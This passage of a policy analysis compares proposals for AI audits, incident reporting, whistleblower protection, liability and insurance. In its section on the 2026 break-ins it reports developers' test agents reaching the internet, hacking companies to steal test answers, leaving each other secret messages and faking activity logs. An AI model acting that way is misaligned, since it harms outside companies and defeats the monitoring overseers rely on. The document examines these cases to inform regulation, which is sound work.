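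The licensed verifiers would have more power. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer simultaneously so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it was responding, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill itself doesn't oblige developers to make the changes a verifier recommends, but it calls for officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

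The most contentious part is the standard verifiers would apply. Under it, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly if they expected to receive few of the benefits. ARI would leave such a decision to the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private firm hired by the developer would make it, using methods that officials approved when they licensed the firm.

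A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This gives it a reason to be careful, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might prosper for years before anyone noticed. A cautious one might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to pick out.

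ARI's plan comes closer to what worked in Gujarat. In its first phase, government staff examine every developer. In the second, the developer also chooses an accredited private verifier for each type of danger, so officials can compare the two sets of findings. In the third, another private verifier, assigned by the government, mostly replaces the government examiners. A marked difference between any two examinations leads to a review and possibly a new investigation. ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer and require verifiers to rotate. The government would keep doing some examinations itself, partly so that it could still recognise bad work.

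The main weakness of ARI's plan is that it needs a strong government team from the first day, but CAISI has a budget of only about $10 million a year. The plan also divides the private work by type of danger. With five types and two verifiers for each, a developer could face ten examinations at once, and the verifiers might all miss a problem that spans several types. Brundage and colleagues would give one lead auditor responsibility for the whole audit. ARI relies on a standing government team to assess the company as a whole, like the teams the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks.

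The two plans also differ on state law. The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including outside audits. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, a court might have to decide whether Illinois's audit requirement counted as new. Under ARI's plan, complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state's rule only if the federal rule was at least as protective, so states could still set stricter requirements.

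### Protection from lawsuits in return for an audit

Some proposals would reward developers for accepting outside checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join and met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models. They would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection laws.

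This could produce results sooner than a government regulator. Companies would have a reason to join without waiting for Congress to agree on detailed rules, and competing bodies could try different methods. Ball thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly. Protecting a careful developer from claims over what its customers did is also somewhat fair, since no safeguard stops every determined criminal.

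Developers might want the protection more than the scrutiny. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment over misuse. The expected cost is $10 million, so a certificate that removed this risk would be worth buying for $1 million even if the audit found nothing. If one certifying body demanded expensive changes and another offered the same protection without them, the second would attract more customers. Ball's plan includes government oversight and safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they would have to counter a strong financial incentive. If they failed, the victim of a cyberattack might be able to sue only the hacker, who might never be found.

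Brundage and colleagues, whose paper lists Ball as a contributor, take no general position on such legal shields. But they warn that granting a broad shield in exchange for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors" would leave almost everyone worse off. They consider the case for protection strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented. Neither ARI nor the FRONTIER Act would give developers immunity for passing an examination.

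An AI auditor is usually a small organisation that a single lawsuit could ruin, so without legal protection it might refuse to examine the most dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries resulting from wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". A negligent verifier could lose its licence but would owe its victims nothing. ARI would allow limited protection while government staff were examining the same risks, and withdraw it as the public came to depend on the private verifier's work.

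ARI's approach is better because it keeps auditors liable when nobody else is checking. Capping damages at a multiple of the audit fee would also keep small audit firms in business without excusing careless work. Developers could use a thorough audit as evidence in court that they had taken reasonable care. A judge could then give less weight to a three-week review than to a year of close inspection, whereas under automatic immunity both would protect the developer equally.

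## Incident reporting and whistleblowing

Things can go wrong in the long periods between yearly audits, so incident reporting requires developers to tell the authorities about a serious failure soon after it happens. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have caused harm but didn't. Companies may not report everything they should, so the authorities also depend on whistleblowers.

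### From an event to a change

A report makes AI safer only if somebody does something differently as a result. Getting that far takes six steps, and each can fail:

1. Someone notices the event. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, may leave no obvious trace or may alter the logs that would give it away.
2. The company classifies the event. Its staff decide whether it meets the legal definition, and they have a reason to decide that it doesn't.
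3. The company reports it. The engineer who knows about it may never tell the lawyers, or the lawyers may wait until the last permitted day.
4. Investigators work out the cause. They may not get the records they need, or they may find the software flaw without asking why nobody had fixed it.
5. The authority passes the lesson to other developers. Secrecy rules can prevent this, even when those developers use similar tests and tools.
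6. Developers fix the problem, and someone checks that the fix works.

The American state laws deal mainly with classifying and reporting. The break-ins of 2026 show how much that leaves out.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw during an internal test and got onto the internet. Mission Local reports that they then hacked Hugging Face, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. The research non-profit METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

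METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. The company limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about the company. Reuters later linked OpenAI to another break-in, which the company had not disclosed. Agents had hijacked a German website in May.

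Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

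CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during testing. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Within a few months, four developers had admitted that models under test had entered real companies' systems. All four probably relied too much on the barriers around their test environments. An early warning from one of them might have helped the others check their own. But no American law required one, so each company decided what to disclose and when.

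### What the laws require

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as the texts from AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly show. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
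- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four events above | The same | The same | Serious harm to people, fundamental rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
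| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
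| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary, from January 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary, by January 2029 | No routine publication |

None of the three state laws requires anyone to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody has been hurt. The thief could use the model to do great harm later, when a warning would be much less useful.

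In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when the company has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to delay by calling its investigation unfinished. In California, the period begins at discovery, which leaves more room for argument. Both approaches depend on someone looking for incidents.

California's incident reporting form has to cover only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Officials must review a developer's report, but the law doesn't require them to investigate the cause or warn other companies. New York's new office may go further, because it can make rules requiring more information after an incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

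The EU asks for much more. The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), and the code of practice sets the deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)) and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It has ten days if someone has died and 15 for most other serious harm. The report must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

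OpenAI has signed the code, so it would probably have had five days to report the attack on Hugging Face if the agents ran on a model it offered in Europe. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model the company has never released.

### Why California's law did not cover the first break-in

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a California legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right under most of the definition of a reportable incident. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, and there is no sign that the attack injured anyone, so they don't apply even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The attack also came nowhere near the threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

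The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, because agents that fake their own logs are using deception against their developer's monitoring. These agents were taking a test, but the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. The test measured hacking skill and wasn't designed to make agents fake their logs, so the exception probably doesn't apply. Mission Local describes the law more narrowly, as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

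The remaining requirement is that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could argue that agents looking for test answers were nowhere near causing a billion dollars of damage. But 700 agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to, and the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control. The statute doesn't specify how to measure an increase in risk or what to compare it with. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but a court could reasonably have reached the opposite one.

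If Anthropic is right that its models concealed nothing in its four cases, the clause on deception can't apply, and no other clause applies unless somebody was hurt.

The company is the first to judge whether an event is reportable, and it does so in private. If it decides the event isn't, the state may never learn of it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first yearly summary may show how many reports the state has received without showing how many reportable events companies failed to report.

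### Rewriting the definition

Lawmakers in two states had considered broader definitions before the break-ins. New York's original bill covered any listed event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The state replaced that wording with California's in March 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

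The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is fair, because the state learns nothing about AI from an employee falling for a phishing email. But a law on losing control of AI ought to cover a developer's own agents breaking into another company. Even OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

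Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of 2026, dozens of which they have now revealed (Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026)). Wiener supports amending the law and wants it to cover more companies.

Under the new threshold, the Hugging Face attack would not have counted as a catastrophe, because nobody was hurt. The clause on deception would be easier to meet, since a model's behavior would have to show an increased risk of only one death or serious injury. But company lawyers could still argue about how much the risk had increased. The separate duty to disclose losses of control would do more, because it would depend on what the model did rather than on a forecast of what it might do next.

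The definition of catastrophic risk also determines what a developer's safety framework must cover, so a lower threshold would require the company to plan for events that might kill one person as well as those that might kill thousands. Legislators could avoid diluting the frameworks by keeping the old threshold for them and writing a separate definition for incidents.

### How aviation learns from near misses

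On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

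A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a report of what happened. Analysts read it, remove anything that identifies the people involved, and add it to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

In return, people who report get limited immunity. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it can still record the violation but won't fine the person or suspend their licence. Several conditions apply:

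- the person sent the report within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the work;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. The immunity lets some careless people escape a penalty, but the FAA would never have heard of most of these mistakes without it, and so probably couldn't have punished them anyway. The reports also give the FAA warnings that may prevent a crash. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, which airlines must report to official investigators.

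The state AI laws combine learning from incidents with punishing developers. Illinois sends every incident report to its Attorney General, the only official who can sue a developer for failing to comply with the law. None of the three states gives a company immunity for reporting. The European Commission tells companies that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That assurance is much weaker than immunity. A company's lawyers will therefore want each report to contain as little as possible.

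AI regulators could copy aviation's system by requiring reports of actual harm and protecting reports of near misses. If agents reach the internet but attack nobody, the developer could report this in confidence to a body that can't fine it. If they break into another company, ordinary law applies. The UK's AISI would suit NASA's role of receiving the confidential reports because it is technically strong and isn't a regulator. The US's CAISI would suit it less well as long as it reports informally to the White House and doesn't publish research.

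Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, however, because the details of an incident could reveal which company it came from. Only a few companies could have had 1,200 agents sharing a secret message board, whereas thousands of pilots might have misread a particular runway sign. Individual engineers would also need protection from their employers, which aviation's immunity rule doesn't provide.

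### Why incident counts are not rates

Without official figures, people often rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects mostly press reports of harm. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor, and the EU is trying to align its own monitoring with the OECD's approach, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

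That doesn't mean AI became 56% more dangerous. A count depends on how many incidents happen, how many of them somebody reports, and how much people use AI. Here is an invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 20% |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 240 |
| Actual incidents per million uses | 1.0 | 0.6 |

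The number of incidents recorded in the database has risen by 140%, while the risk per use has fallen by 40%. With different numbers, the count could fall while the risk rose. Journalists also prefer famous companies and vivid stories, so a celebrity deepfake is more likely to enter a database than a benefits claim that software wrongly refused. Failures inside a developer usually enter only when the company chooses to publish them.

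Aviation's near-miss reports have the same limitation. They can show that a type of failure exists but not how common it is, though many similar reports may justify an investigation. Aviation accident rates are calculated by dividing the number of accidents, which must be reported, by the number of flights. An AI regulator could calculate a similar rate if developers had to report how many times their agents exceeded their permissions, how many hours the agents ran, and at what level of access. None of the three state laws requires this.

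### Whistleblowers

SB 53 provides no systematic way to check that a developer reports what it should. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Before the bill passed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider choosing to speak.

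The law protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer can't punish or silence them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

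These protections are strong but cover only a small group. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An older California law fills part of the gap. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* points out that it protects all employees who report a violation of any law, including SB 53's reporting rules.

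| Who speaks, and about what | Protection in California |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger | SB 53 |
| Any employee tells the authorities that the company has broken the law | Older whistleblower law |
| An engineer without a safety role reports a danger that breaks no law | Neither |
| A contractor reports either | Neither |
| A safety tester tells a journalist | Neither |

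The narrow definition of an incident makes this worse. Suppose an OpenAI engineer who worked on training, not safety, had found the agents' message board and wanted to tell the state. If the break-in wasn't reportable, the company broke no reporting rule by keeping quiet. To rely on the older law, the engineer would need good reason to think OpenAI had broken some other rule, such as a promise in its own safety framework, and few engineers would want to risk their careers on that.

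Illinois copies California's definition of a covered employee. New York's final law has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. New York may therefore protect many AI workers better than California does.

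The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, goes further still. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, including those who go public if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. British law protects workers who disclose crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety, but the Commons committee lists insufficient protection among its ten gaps. Because Britain has no frontier AI statute, a whistleblower there may also struggle to name a duty that the company has broken.

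Legal protection doesn't remove every reason to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after they became public. Some employees now protest openly. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety. Such protests show that insiders are worried, but regulators need specifics, such as which model did what and when.

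Whistleblowers can also be mistaken or act in bad faith. A junior engineer may mistake a planned test for an AI system escaping, or use a safety complaint in a dispute over pay. This risk is a good reason to send reports first to officials who can check them in private, but it does little to justify limiting protection to safety staff, because the engineers who run the systems may be the first to notice a problem.

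### Overload, secrecy and security

Critics of wider reporting warn that officials would receive so many trivial reports that they would miss the serious ones. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and its monitoring software flags one in 10,000, or 1,000 a day. If each flag takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs more than 30 full-time staff, and a state office that received every flag would need the same number for each such developer.

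The objection is a good reason not to require a report for every flag, but it doesn't rule out a wider definition. Developers could check the flags themselves, report confirmed break-ins and escapes one by one, and send a monthly total of the minor cases. Regulators can also avoid asking for the same report twice. The European Commission has proposed that companies using high-risk AI in sectors with equivalent reporting duties should mostly report under those sectors' rules, and report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*).

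Companies also worry that incident reports could reveal how they train or test their models. The state laws largely address this by exempting the reports from public records requests and leaving trade secrets out of the yearly summaries. These protections may go too far. There are so few developers that a detailed summary would identify the company even without naming it, so officials may cut details that other developers could learn from. A better rule would let the state send other developers a technical warning within days, without the company's name or code, and publish a fuller account once nobody could exploit the flaw.

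The danger of leaks is more serious. A good report on how agents escaped a test could help someone attack the same software, and a state emergency office is easier to hack than a frontier developer. Software companies already handle this problem by telling the maker of a faulty program first and often allowing about 90 days for a repair before publishing. An AI developer could likewise tell the state at once that an incident had happened, how bad it was and who was affected, and keep the technical details on its own premises for inspectors to read. Sending out fewer copies of reports would also reduce the risk of leaks. If an equivalent federal reporting rule ever exists, developers that follow it won't have to file with California as well, but New York will still require a copy of every report.

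## Fines, liability and insurance

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent accidents, while incident reports help others learn from them. Suppose $5 million worth of better filters would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $10 million. A company that would have to pay for the accident will buy the filters without a regulator telling it to. It probably also knows better than an official which filters work. Fines create a similar incentive, but the state collects the money and the amount may have little to do with the harm.

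### What an injured person must prove

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive. The kind of claim determines what such a family must prove.

**Negligence** is carelessness that causes harm. The family would have to show that OpenAI owed their daughter a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her death. Skipping the $5 million filters could be negligent, because they cost less than the harm they would prevent, but a company that bought them might owe nothing if an accident happened anyway.

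**Strict liability** makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts have traditionally applied it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The victim needs to prove only that the activity caused the harm. Since being careful is no defence, the company has a reason to consider whether to carry on the activity at all.

**Product liability** makes a seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product. In many US states, a claimant who says the design was defective must show that a reasonable, safer design was available. California is more generous to claimants, who can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or show that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

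| Claim | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and harm | Few agreed standards of care; the evidence is in the developer's files |
| Strict liability | Causation and harm | Courts rarely extend it to new activities |
| Product liability | A defect, causation and harm | Whether software is a product, and what a safer model would look like |

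Causation is hard to establish under all three. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have replaced the version the victim used. Courts have also often treated suicide as the person's own act, and therefore not legally caused by the defendant's conduct.

In the US and England, a careless company also usually owes strangers nothing for purely financial losses. If criminals used a model to shut down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose a week's sales and have no claim against the developer.

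### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes liability for some AI harms easier to prove. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots.

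A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right. The company can then try to disprove it. The company is also liable for defects that it introduces through updates, or that it fails to fix when it controls the updates.

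The directive doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool can't use it to claim compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of these claims. It applied to cases that depend on someone's fault, and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those victims must now rely on national laws, which differ between member states.

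Free open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt. Companies can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. This exception could be large for a frontier model whose behaviour surprises even its developer.

### The chatbot lawsuits

American courts are working out the same questions case by case. The first major suit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

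In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including the product liability and wrongful death claims, as the plaintiffs' law firm Wisner Baum notes. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution at that stage. The ruling helped later claimants, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

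Fortune (2026) reported in January that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle several cases, with no admission of liability in the filings. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are confidential, so other developers can't tell how much an unsafe chatbot might cost them. Because the cases were settled, no judge or jury has decided whether the design caused the deaths.

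The cases against OpenAI may provide one. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By August the court had got as far as appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). A federal judge has also declined to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

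In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint says he had no history of mental health problems, which would make it harder to blame an earlier illness. OpenAI has defended an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, by arguing that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Even if a jury accepted both sides' facts, it would still have to decide whether a safer design would have saved him.

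The lawsuits seem to have led companies to change their products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Raine's parents sued, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. But the changes came after children had died, more than a year later in Setzer's case.

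### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Operating costs were probably the larger problem, and the company would have been in trouble even without any lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, says the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

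Character.AI has little money to pay anyone it harmed. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The company announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and certain other assets, and a company called Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million for the platform. Only $24.7 million of the second bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With Disney's $20 million, that makes $44.7 million. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose more than $20 million between filing for bankruptcy and the planned closing date of 31 December.

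When a company goes bankrupt, injured people are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and they share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. A bankruptcy filing also pauses most lawsuits against the company. A state enforcing its own laws can generally continue its case, as the Kentucky Attorney General may do with the complaint filed in January, but it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process.

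Claimants may not be able to pursue the buyer either. According to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before it raised its bid, requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" that took place before the sale. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If the order includes that finding, a family harmed by the app in 2025 could have no claim against its new owner, even if the app continues under the same name.

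That leaves the other defendants and any insurance policy the company had. Google isn't bankrupt. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling on Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, stops a bankruptcy plan from wiping out claims against parties that aren't bankrupt without the claimants' consent. But claimants must prove that Google was responsible. The families who settled in January may have been paid before the bankruptcy filing, but the settlement terms are secret.

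### When the harm is larger than the company

Character.AI was worth $1 billion in 2023. Its difficulties are small compared with those a catastrophe would cause. Suppose an accident would cost £100 billion, the developer has £10 billion, and a £200 million precaution would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Everyone | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | £100 billion | £10 billion |
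| Expected loss avoided by the precaution | £500 million | £50 million |
| Is the precaution worth £200 million? | Yes | No |

The developer can lose only what it has, so it pays for only a tenth of the harm and declines a precaution whose benefit to society would be two and a half times its cost. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Higher damages won't help, because the company couldn't pay them.

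Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the developer had to insure the full £100 billion, a fair premium would be about £1 billion a year without the precaution and £500 million with it. The precaution would then cut the premium by £500 million, more than its £200 million cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that insurance turns the expected loss into regular payments made in advance, and that it has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never pay.

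There is good evidence from the oil industry that requiring firms to buy financial cover can reduce harm. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy a bond to cover environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, and water contamination fell sharply. But a bond company can look up how many wells a producer has abandoned, while an insurer has no comparable record for frontier models. If the insurer charged every AI developer the same premium, a developer could not lower its premium by taking precautions.

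Another remedy is a shared pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the owner of a large US reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Liability is capped at the total, about $16 billion. The contributions give owners a reason to care about one another's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

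*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) would adapt this for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. The law would cap their liability well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to insure up to the cap. The cap makes the risk insurable, and because only one party is liable, victims don't have to work out whom to sue.

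The US has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear pool's $16 billion, which is itself far below £100 billion. A cap also leaves victims to bear any losses above it unless the government pays. Competitors that guard their training methods may refuse to inspect one another, though a pool could hire independent inspectors.

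A third idea is for courts to award punitive damages when a smaller harm reveals a risk of an uninsurable one. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes this proposal, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. If 50 small accidents typically happened for every £100 billion disaster of the same kind, a court could add £2 billion to the damages for each small accident. A company with £10 billion could pay that, and over time the payments would match the expected cost of the disaster.

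But nobody knows whether the right number is 50 or 5,000. Such damages might also violate the constitutional right to due process, since the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. Damages of £2 billion for a £10 million accident would be 200 times the harm. The proposal also works only if someone has been harmed and can sue, so it doesn't cover a near miss in which agents escape and are caught before doing damage.

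*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee that reflects their risk. The fee would take effect before any accident, but officials would have to set it from expert guesses. The paper concedes that governments couldn't compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe either.

### What insurers cover now

A compulsory scheme would need insurers to cover AI, but they have been moving to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a company's general liability policy won't pay for injuries arising from the technology. In late 2025 WR Berkley and other large insurers had asked US regulators to approve exclusions of their own. Insurers normally rely on accidents being separate, and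 they fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

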